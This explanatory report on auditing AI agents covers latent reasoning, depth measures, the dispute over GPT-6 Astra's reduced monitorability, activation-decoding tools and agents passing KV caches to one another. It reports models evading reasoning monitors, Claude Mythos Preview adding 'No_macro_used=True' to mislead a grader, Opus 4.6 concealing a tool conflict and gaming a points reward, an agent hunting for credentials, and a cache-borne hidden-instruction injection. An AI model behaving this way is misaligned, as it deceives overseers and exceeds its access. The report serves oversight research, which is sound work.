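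Depth figures from different methods aren't comparable. Redwood Research's careful bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same model, mainly because Redwood's method allows each operation in the circuit to do more. An investigator who gets a depth figure from a provider should also ask for a well-known open model's figure, calculated by the same method.

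### What depth doesn't measure

A model's depth limits how long a chain of unwritten reasoning can be, but it doesn't show how well the model uses that depth. Researchers can train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in one forward pass, which shortens its traces without changing its depth. Tests of what models can do without writing, such as *Think Fast*, measure this ability directly. Developers can run these tests only after training, but they can calculate depth before training starts.

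The measure can also give too high a figure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long procedure for rescaling numbers. Each run takes 100 operations, which adds 12,200 to the total. But the procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can do little, if any, reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its own definition.

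A low depth doesn't mean that people can understand the trace or that it is honest. Under Redwood Research's rules, tokens count as readable even if training has turned the trace into gibberish, and a text diffusion model's drafts count even if nobody could follow them. A model with a low depth may also still take short unwritten steps, such as deferring to the director's taste for Northline.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

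The argument about latent reasoning became public on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, which OpenAI had reportedly used in part of the model (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

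Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to the attack on Hugging Face that July, when reading the agents' reasoning had been one of the only ways to piece together what happened.

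Many of the critics worried less about Astra than about later models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra's reasoning would be much harder to monitor, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. He feared that OpenAI could greatly increase recurrence later.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring of reasoning traces was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes", and he promised to write about those reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked Pachocki to lead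 work on an industry-wide technical standard.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

It isn't entirely clear whether OpenAI has admitted to using loops. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but he says there was no official confirmation and notes that Pachocki's figure could also describe a model with more ordinary layers.

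### Whether the architecture is to blame

Raschka doubts that looping made Astra harder to monitor. A looped model still writes a trace, and the loops only add computation before each token. Kahn wrongly describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language. Raschka attributes Astra's shorter traces mainly to its ability, since a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it has less to write down. He notes that of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

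Shorter traces probably aren't the whole explanation. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths". Astra also had greater control over its trace when traces of similar length were compared. Neither result shows that loops were responsible, since a change in training could have produced both.

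Redwood Research considers the cause of Astra's large gain in what it can do without writing unclear, but thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023, not with Astra's immediate predecessor. If that predecessor had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's, then Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor. Redwood Research regards an increase of two or three times as possible. The gain would fit such an increase, but it would also fit better training at the same depth.

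Pachocki's statement makes it very unlikely that Astra takes hundreds of latent steps between tokens, because that would make it hundreds of times as deep as GPT-4. This assumes that the statement is accurate and that OpenAI counted depth as Redwood Research does. But Pachocki gave no figure for GPT-4 and didn't explain how OpenAI counts. The method matters if passes share cache slots, because counting depth for one token at a time would miss chains that run through many tokens.

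*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* suggests a loop count of three or four, but this is a guess based on Pachocki's statement. That many loops needn't mean three or four times GPT-4's depth, since a model can loop a short stack of layers or only part of a longer one.

To find out how much the architecture matters, researchers would have to train two models in the same way at different depths and compare their traces, which only OpenAI could do for Astra. The cause makes little difference to someone reading an Astra log, because the trace is weaker evidence than one from Sol either way. It matters more for predicting future models. In the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, one commenter sees no more reason to worry about a looped model than about an ordinary one of the same depth. The commenter is still more concerned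 about loops, because a developer can save compute by training with a few and then add more later, which is harder to do with ordinary layers.

### What developers have disclosed since

Pachocki said in September that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture. The company's next major safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card's seven main points. One is that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The decline that began with GPT-6 Astra has therefore continued, although monitors that could see both the trace and the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. None of the seven points concerns depth or loops, so they don't help to explain the decline.

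Outsiders know more about open-weight models because they can inspect the code. They can see that Ouro loops its layers, that DiffusionGemma carries latent state and that Kimi-K3 uses a form of DeltaNet. Redwood Research has no depth figures for closed models but would be surprised if any had a depth above about 34,000. It has proposed that companies publish which architectures they think would reduce monitorability and how they would identify such architectures.

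For now, an investigator with a log from a closed model has to ask the provider how many times each layer runs for a token and whether anything other than sampled tokens passes from one step to the next. If something else is passed on, the investigator also needs to know whether the software adds random noise to it and, if so, whether anyone saved the seed.

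## Translating activations and latent steps into words

An investigator who has an agent's activations, whether saved or recomputed, still needs to interpret them. Several tools turn activations into words or a yes-or-no verdict, and these sometimes reveal information that a written trace omits. They can also mislead, because an activation can contain information that the model never uses.

### Probes and vocabulary projection

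A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To train one, a researcher collects activations from many cases in which they already know whether the property is present. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a learned constant.

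To build a probe for the Northline question, the auditor would need activations from many bookings, each labeled by whether a stray remark had changed the choice. They could get the labels by rerunning each booking without the remark. They could then use the trained probe to classify a new booking without rerunning it. The probe couldn't reveal anything the auditor hadn't thought to look for, such as the agent's mistaken assumption that one of the other companies had closed.

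In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues run a probe at every token of a reasoning trace, which gives a curve instead of a single reading. For the freight agent, such a curve might show that Northline was already the likely choice before the agent had compared any prices in its trace.

Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's usual next-token scoring to activations from an earlier layer or a latent step, then lists the highest-scoring tokens.

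*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from a small Coconut model, which feeds its hidden states back in as input. The model had to work out how long Carmen spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct working is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model wrote only the answer, but when its latent steps were projected into tokens, 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at one step, in that order. Projection suits numbers and names better than plans, because it produces only single tokens. Even in arithmetic, the signs for adding and multiplying rarely appeared.

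### Descriptions in ordinary language

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a tool that writes a short description of an activation. A natural language autoencoder, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to the original *h*. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

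FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what always guessing h̄ would give.

This score doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, whether or not it looks like English. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

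*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a fine-tuned version of the model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. The auditor could ask an oracle whether the director's taste affected the booking, but the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by about 10%, and that oracles made up confident answers. An autoencoder also makes things up, but its input contains no question that hints at what the investigator hopes to find.

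The Anthropic researchers released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so the freight auditor might be able to download one.

### How far to trust a description

Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An auditor can use the log to check claims about the text, but not claims about the model's reasoning.

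Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Similarly, a courier can find a building from the description "the house with the red door beside the bakery" without learning what goes on inside.

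Later tests support this objection. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes training autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model, and measuring how useful their descriptions were at different stages. Every measure improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem and at revealing which era a book came from. A high reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to whether a description will help an auditor.

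One of their tests resembles the Northline question. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then a 31st with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the marker to see whether it had caused the mistake. A language model then tried to work out the cause from a description of the activation at the marker. It stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes that helped on other tests helped much here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with different input. They cite another study in which several tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

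For the freight booking, comparing fifty runs with the remark to fifty without it is still better evidence than any description. Descriptions are more useful when the auditor doesn't yet have a theory to test. In another experiment, a tool was broken, so the model invented a record and didn't admit it. Descriptions of its activations sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records".

The computation required limits how much of a long log an investigator can examine this way. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made an invention easier to find if it ran through the whole stretch, but hid a secret word that appeared mainly at one position.

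### Findings that the written text lacked

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum using a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. A message log would contain both numbers but no explanation. The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal component contributes to an answer, also indicated that the model had computed the result in advance.

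They checked another finding by changing the activations. The system prompt contained a line of code that awarded points for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, such as 42, without mentioning the points. When the researchers left out the line of code, it always gave an odd number. The descriptions referred to the reward and to the possibility that the exchange was a test. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers:

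1. took the description at the token that closed the line of code, and changed "rewarded" to "penalised";
2. ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, which gave two activations;
3. subtracted one from the other, leaving a list of numbers that represented the edit;
4. added that list to the model's activations at the same token and let it answer.

The model became much more likely to give an odd number. Adding a random list had less effect, and every answer was still a number, so the edit hadn't simply disrupted the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept only that the state affected the choice. The state could also have been a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain output, and the edit may have worked much as a new line in the prompt would.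 The weaker conclusion is still useful to an investigator because it connects the unmentioned reward to the answer.

This experiment followed an episode in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's instructions ruled out macros (short commands that stand for longer ones), but it used one and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its script. In the descriptions, that line was a way to mislead a grader, but nothing in the written output indicated this. The experiment with even numbers makes this interpretation more plausible, though it used a different model and task.

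Changing activations can also show that a component has a more complicated effect than its label suggests. Components are directions that recur in the activations, and people label them by looking at the text that activates them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an agent that searched a running program's memory for credentials it didn't have. During the search, the researchers saw activity in a component they had labelled "unsafe and risky code". When they weakened it, the agent did the task by ordinary means and never considered the search. When they strengthened it, the agent also searched less, because it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. They concluded that the component represents both the risky action and something like disapproval of it, so its activity alone doesn't show whether it was encouraging or discouraging the action.

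### Decoding latent steps

When a model reasons without writing out its steps, these tools may be the only way to learn anything about them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied Coconut and a similar design, CODI, using versions built on GPT-2 small and on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Each model took six latent steps before answering.

They first tested whether the models needed the latent steps. On two sets of logic problems, they cut the latent reasoning short and made the models answer. The models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps before their answers settled. Most of the latent models' apparent advantage over models that answer immediately disappeared when both kinds had the same training. On grade-school arithmetic, the latent models did need some of their steps.

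For the arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the top ten tokens at every step and searched the lists for a complete correct solution, with each result appearing after the numbers that produced it. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance matches were rare. These searches could take numbers from the question. When every number had to come from the latent steps, the rate for correctly answered problems fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models.

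An investigator with a real log may not know the correct solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover a solution without it. They guessed a calculation that would produce the decoded number at each step, then changed one of its inputs in the question and checked whether the decoded number changed as expected. In Carmen's problem, reducing the crosswords from 3 to 2 should change the decoded 30 to 20. If it stays at 30, the guess is probably wrong. For the best model, every calculation passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correct answers, and all three in 67%. Wrong answers had verifiable solutions much less often, so failing to find one could be a sign that the answer is wrong.

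Decoding also needs care because the latent steps contained the correct solution for roughly a quarter to a third of the wrong answers. Usually an incorrect solution was present more strongly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim that the models used the decoded solutions.

### The same patterns in control models

Two months later, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for these patterns in models without the mechanism that the patterns were supposed to reveal. Their main control model had extra positions for thinking, filled with learned tokens, but never fed its hidden states back in. If decoded intermediate results are a sign of latent reasoning passed from step to step, this model should show fewer of them than CODI, but in arithmetic it showed more.

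The control also reproduced a well-known finding about Coconut. On problems that involve following a chain of categories, Coconut's latent steps seem to hold several possible paths and then narrow them down, which its developers interpreted as a search. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but had its training stages partly mixed up showed the reverse of this narrowing.

Aswal and colleagues then had the models answer without the thinking steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without these steps, for models based on GPT-2 small.

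| Model | Category chains, with | Category chains, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed training | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

In arithmetic, the control had more decodable results than CODI but lost only 5 points without its thinking steps, while CODI lost 16. How much an investigator can decode from the steps is therefore a poor measure of how much the model depends on them, and a readable solution doesn't prove how the model reached its answer. These results don't contradict Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who also found that latent steps matter for arithmetic but hardly at all for logic.

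### Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

The most common error with all these tools is to assume that a pattern found in the activations caused the answer. A thermometer tracks a room's temperature, but warming the thermometer with a hand doesn't heat the room. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes something similar in language models. Probes could detect when a model was making something up, but pushing the activations along the direction the probes had found corrected 0% of the errors.

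Researchers can test an explanation of an activation pattern by changing the pattern and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld base their standard on a 2025 experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a component associated with Texas was active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that component and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should have made no difference if the component had merely accompanied the answer.

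With latent steps, a researcher can swap in activations from another run. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem, ran it on a second with a different answer, and then repeated the second run with some activations copied from the first. They measured how far this moved the output back towards the first run's:

effect = 1 − (divergence from the first run after copying) / (divergence before copying)

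A value of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the first run's output, and 0 means they had no effect. On the category problems, copying the latent steps had no effect. On the arithmetic problems, copying all the latent steps together was the most effective change for Coconut and CODI, even though the prompt was still from the other problem.

If deleting a latent step leaves the answer unchanged, the step may still have contributed to the original answer, because a model may have several routes to an answer and use another when one is removed. Coconut did just as well on the category problems without its latent steps, but strongly amplifying certain directions within those steps changed its answers more often than amplifying random ones. The steps could therefore influence the model even when it didn't need them. A large change can also push a model into a state it would never reach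 by itself, so the effect of the change may not match the step's role in the original run.

The freight auditor could apply the same test if a projection ranked "Northline" first at the end of the director's email. The auditor would replace the director's remark with a neutral sentence of the same number of tokens, copy in the activations from the original remark, and count how often the agent books Northline. They would then repeat the test with activations from an unrelated sentence. If only the original activations restore the bookings, the model was using them. If both sets do, or neither does, the projection hasn't explained the booking.

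*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four model designs that reason about images in latent steps. For each design, accuracy stayed roughly the same when the latent steps were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative substitute. Decoding those steps might produce something readable, but it would be unlikely to explain the model's answers.

### Monitoring written and latent reasoning

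An auditor may care more about whether someone improperly influenced a model's answer than about how the model reached it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared how easily monitors could detect such influence in models that reasoned in text, in latent steps or not at all. All came from the same billion-parameter Llama model. Each question appeared with and without a user's suggestion of the correct answer, and a case counted as influence only if the suggestion changed the model's answer to match. The monitors saw only the version with the suggestion.

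The table shows results on questions from datasets that the monitors hadn't trained on. The score is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen influenced case above an uninfluenced one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The text monitor read the answer along with either the written reasoning or a vocabulary projection of the latent steps. The probe read activations at the answer.

| Model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Social questions, text | Social questions, probe |
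|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning (answer only) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

SIM-CoT is a version of CODI whose training ties each latent step to a written one. This didn't make it easier to monitor. The kind of question mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words. In mathematics, influence often left a visible contradiction. Among the written traces, the answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of influenced cases and only 4% of the others. On everyday questions, a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option, so the text contained much less evidence of influence, and projections of the latent steps were mostly unreadable.

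Ferreira and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples of the influence they were looking for, in models they had also trained to follow such suggestions. This may explain why the probes succeeded even though Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions reveal little about whether a hint caused a mistake. An investigator with one suspicious booking usually has no labelled examples, but a probe is worth trying if they can make some by rerunning similar bookings. The probe should be tested on new kinds of cases before anyone relies on it, since the performance of SIM-CoT's probe fell almost to the level of guessing on the social questions.

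### Whether latent steps could be easier to read than text

The LessWrong forum post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that latent reasoning could help people understand a model, while most safety researchers think it makes this harder. The author puts the chance that the post's main point is false at about 80%. The author expects written traces to become unreadable anyway as companies train models harder, leaving investigators with long strings of odd tokens that each depend on many others. A latent step can replace a whole sentence, so a good enough tool might translate that single step more easily than the string. The author also expects training on a model's answers to distort latent steps less than written ones, because latent steps look so different from answers.

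According to the post, its weakest point is that one step may combine several ideas that are hard to separate. A commenter questioned whether latent models compress a thought into a single step at all. Another replied that most of a model's computation already happens between its layers without reaching text, so researchers have to learn to read activations whichever design is adopted.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered complete solutions from only six steps, which gives the argument some support. But their models had between 124 million and about a billion parameters and solved school arithmetic, in which a step is often a single number. A step in an agent's plan to repair a program or choose a supplier would be much harder to recognise in a list of ten tokens. Coconut and CODI learned their latent steps by replacing or imitating written ones, which may be why the steps resemble written arithmetic.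 Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may not work on models that learn latent reasoning from the start of their training, with fewer written examples to imitate.

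## Finding state that agents pass to one another outside their messages

When several agents work on a task together, the software running them can pass one agent's KV cache or hidden states directly to the next agent in place of a written message. Researchers call this latent communication. A log can then contain every word that each agent read and wrote and still omit what one agent passed to another. An investigator who finds such a transfer can't read it, unlike text that agents leave for one another on unsanctioned channels. The investigator has to establish that the transfer took place, what it was computed from and whether it affected the result.

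### Attaching one agent's cache to another's

The transfer is simplest when both agents run on the same model. Jin and colleagues describe the steps in detail.

1. The sender processes its instructions and the user's request and generates its output. The software now has keys and values for all of that text, in every layer.
2. The software processes the receiver's system prompt separately, which gives a second, shorter cache.
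3. It joins the two caches layer by layer, with the receiver's system prompt first and the sender's entries after it.
4. It renumbers the sender's entries. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that grows with the position. If the receiver's system prompt takes up positions 1 to 300, the sender's first token moves from position 1 to 301, so the software rotates its key by a further 300 positions' worth. The values contain no such rotation and stay as they are.
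5. The receiver generates its reply from the combined cache, much as if it had read the sender's text itself.

In this version the sender still produces words, although the receiver never gets them as text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent produces words. Each of the others takes up to 80 latent steps, feeding its final hidden state back in as Coconut does. The models are ordinary ones that never learned to accept hidden states as input, so the software first multiplies each hidden state by a fixed matrix that makes it resemble a word's vector. It then puts the sender's whole cache, including the latent steps, in front of the receiver's.

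### Four agents and one written answer

Suppose the freight company's customer replaces its single purchasing agent with four: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, the roles Zou and colleagues used when their agents worked in sequence. All four run on the 80-layer model described earlier, whose cache takes 327,680 bytes per position. They all get the request and the three quotes, but only the planner reads the email about the operations director.

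| Agent | Tokens it reads | Latent steps | Positions it passes on | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1,160 | 40 | 1,200 | 393 MB |
| Critic | 360 | 40 | 1,600 | 524 MB |
| Refiner | 360 | 40 | 2,000 | 655 MB |
| Solver | 360 | None | None; it writes the booking | |

Each agent adds its own entries to the cache it received, so the solver starts with 2,000 positions, or 655 MB, from the other three. These include the planner's entries for the email, and the solver attended to them, so the remark could have influenced the booking. The log of messages between the agents is empty. An auditor who reads the solver's input will find the quotes but no mention of the director, and might wrongly rule out that influence.

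LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts latent steps into readable text. An operator would have to run it, and readers would need to treat the text with the same caution as any other decoding of activations.

### Translating between different models

A cache from one model is normally useless to another, because the two differ in their layers, their vocabularies and the way they represent information. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to translate. Both models read the same question. For each of the receiver's layers, the network combines the two models' cache entries and adds the result to the receiver's own:

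new cache = receiver's cache + gate × F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

The gate is a learned switch that controls whether a layer receives anything from the sender. Adding to the receiver's cache, rather than replacing it, is essential. When the researchers replaced it with the translated cache, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 21%, compared with 48% for the full method.

Fu and colleagues' receiver always sees the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, wanted a receiver that could work without it. They first measured how much of the cache such a receiver needs by passing caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and deleting parts. The model has 288 sets of keys and values. When the receiver could see the question, keeping 10 sets gave 88.3% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 91.7% for all 288. When it couldn't, accuracy was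 still low with 150 sets.

Their translator therefore tries to reproduce the whole cache. It undoes the sender's position rotations, converts each set with its own small network, and applies the receiver's rotations. They trained it first to match the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then to produce good answers. In a test with three agents, two read separate documents before anyone asked a question, and the third later answered the question using their caches.

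Each pair of models needs its own translator, and several later designs are meant to reduce or avoid the work this takes. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) combines several translators, weighted by a gate. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) translates between models that split text into tokens differently. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes CacheFuse, a method that needs no training.

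### The case for replacing text

Developers want agents to pass state directly mainly because writing text is slow. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, while translating and merging its cache took 90 milliseconds. Across their main tests, Cache-to-Cache was about 2.5 times as fast as text and 3% to 5% more accurate. With CacheFuse, the receiver produced its first token up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

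Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with teams whose agents had the same roles but wrote to one another. LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate when agents worked in a line, and 4.6% more accurate when specialists reported to a summariser. The two LatentMAS setups ran about four times as fast and produced 71% and 84% fewer output tokens. Accuracy did not always improve. With Qwen3-14B, the score on one programming benchmark rose from 81.1% to 86.5%, but with Qwen3-4B, the score on school mathematics fell from 89.8% to 88.2%.

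They also argue that latent steps can hold far more than words. Suppose each of the *d* numbers in a hidden state corresponds to an independent feature that can be positive, negative or absent. There are then 3ᵈ possible states, and text drawn from a vocabulary of *V* tokens needs at least

d × ln 3 / ln V

tokens to distinguish them all. Qwen3-4B has hidden states of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000, which gives 236 tokens for each latent step. This is what a step could hold if the assumption were true, not a measurement of what any step does hold.

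Chen and colleagues' results depend less on theory. When only the sender saw the question, receivers using translated caches solved 82% to 91% of school mathematics problems, compared with 19% to 57% for receivers using written messages. The sender composed those messages itself, though, and the receivers would presumably have done much better if it had copied out the question. In the test with three agents, agents using caches also outperformed a single agent that had all the documents as text, by 56% to 36% in one configuration. The researchers had trained the translator on that task, which may explain part of the difference.

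Jin and colleagues hid an extra instruction, to answer in Chinese, in the middle of a long text. The receiving model followed it 15.6% of the time when it got the text as words and 73.3% of the time when it got the cache. They present this as a sign that caches preserve tasks that a reader of long text would forget. It is also a security concern, because an attacker could have hidden the instruction.

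### Swapping the caches

None of these comparisons shows what the cache contributed. A receiver might do better because the cache holds useful work on the question, or because any well-formed cache helps, for example by prompting it to answer in the right format. Cheng, Das and Ramnath separated these explanations in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026) by giving receivers the wrong caches. They ran questions in batches of 20 and, in one condition, gave each receiver the cache from a different question in the same batch. Because the set of caches was unchanged, any loss of accuracy had to come from the mismatch. In other conditions, they filled the cache with zeros or with random numbers of a similar size.

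They first tested whether a cache could deliver a fact that the receiver could not get any other way. The sender's prompt contained four invented statements, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver's prompt contained only a question about which of four names went with a given word, so guessing would score 25%. A neutral cache came from a sender whose prompt contained four similar statements that didn't help answer the question. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over three runs of 500 questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the receiver.

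| System | Right cache | Another question's cache | Neutral cache | Zeros | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 11 | 24 | 2 | Full transfer |
| KVComm | 32 | 23 | 24 | 24 | Partial transfer |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23 | 23 | 21 | 6 | No transfer of the fact detected |

With LatentMAS, the receiver answered every question correctly. With mismatched caches, its accuracy was 11%, below chance, because it relied on their contents. About 64% of its answers were correct for the question the cache had come from. The result held for four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only about 85%. It also held when ordinary sentences replaced the list of invented words.

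KVComm passes on the cache from only some layers, 11 of 36 in this test. In all three runs it did better with the right cache than with any other, but its advantage was roughly a tenth of LatentMAS's. Cheng and colleagues had chosen those layers using examples of the same task, which should have helped KVComm.

Cache-to-Cache did much better with a real cache than with zeros, although which real cache the receiver got made no detectable difference. This doesn't discredit the gains Fu and colleagues reported, because most of those involved a much smaller receiver, and their receivers could see the question. But Chen and colleagues also found that Cache-to-Cache hardly worked when the receiver couldn't see the question, solving at most 3% of a set of harder mathematics problems.

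Cheng and colleagues then tested LatentMAS on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could see the whole question and solve it alone. The table gives percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Model and test | Right cache | Another question's cache | Zeros | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, school science | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
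| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 95.6 |

On the medical questions, the right cache added 11 points compared with no cache, but another patient's cache added nearly as much, so a comparison with no cache can mislead. Some of this generic benefit came from better formatting. The scoring program couldn't read 554 of 2,500 answers when there was no cache, compared with 34 when the model had the right one. On the science questions, the smaller model did better alone than with any help from the other agents.

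Cheng and colleagues set a threshold of 2.8 points in advance, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues reported. The benefit of having the right cache was smaller than that in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark. Only one combination, Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, had a detectable benefit, of 1.5 points. They found no benefit with Mistral-Nemo-12B, but the results varied too much to rule out one of 2.8 points. Random numbers reduced accuracy almost to zero nearly everywhere, so the receivers weren't ignoring the cache.

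The audit didn't compare caches with text, and it doesn't dispute the gains in speed. It does undermine the usual explanation for the gains in accuracy, that agents benefit from one another's latent thoughts about the problem. The useful result for an investigator is that a cache matters most when the sender knew something the receiver didn't. In the freight example, the solver had the quotes, so the planner's work on prices may have added little. But only the planner had read the email, so the cache is a plausible route for the director's remark. The auditor can test this by repeating the earlier comparison with a neutral sentence, changing only the email that the planner reads and passing the planner's new cache along the chain of agents.

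### Signs of a transfer

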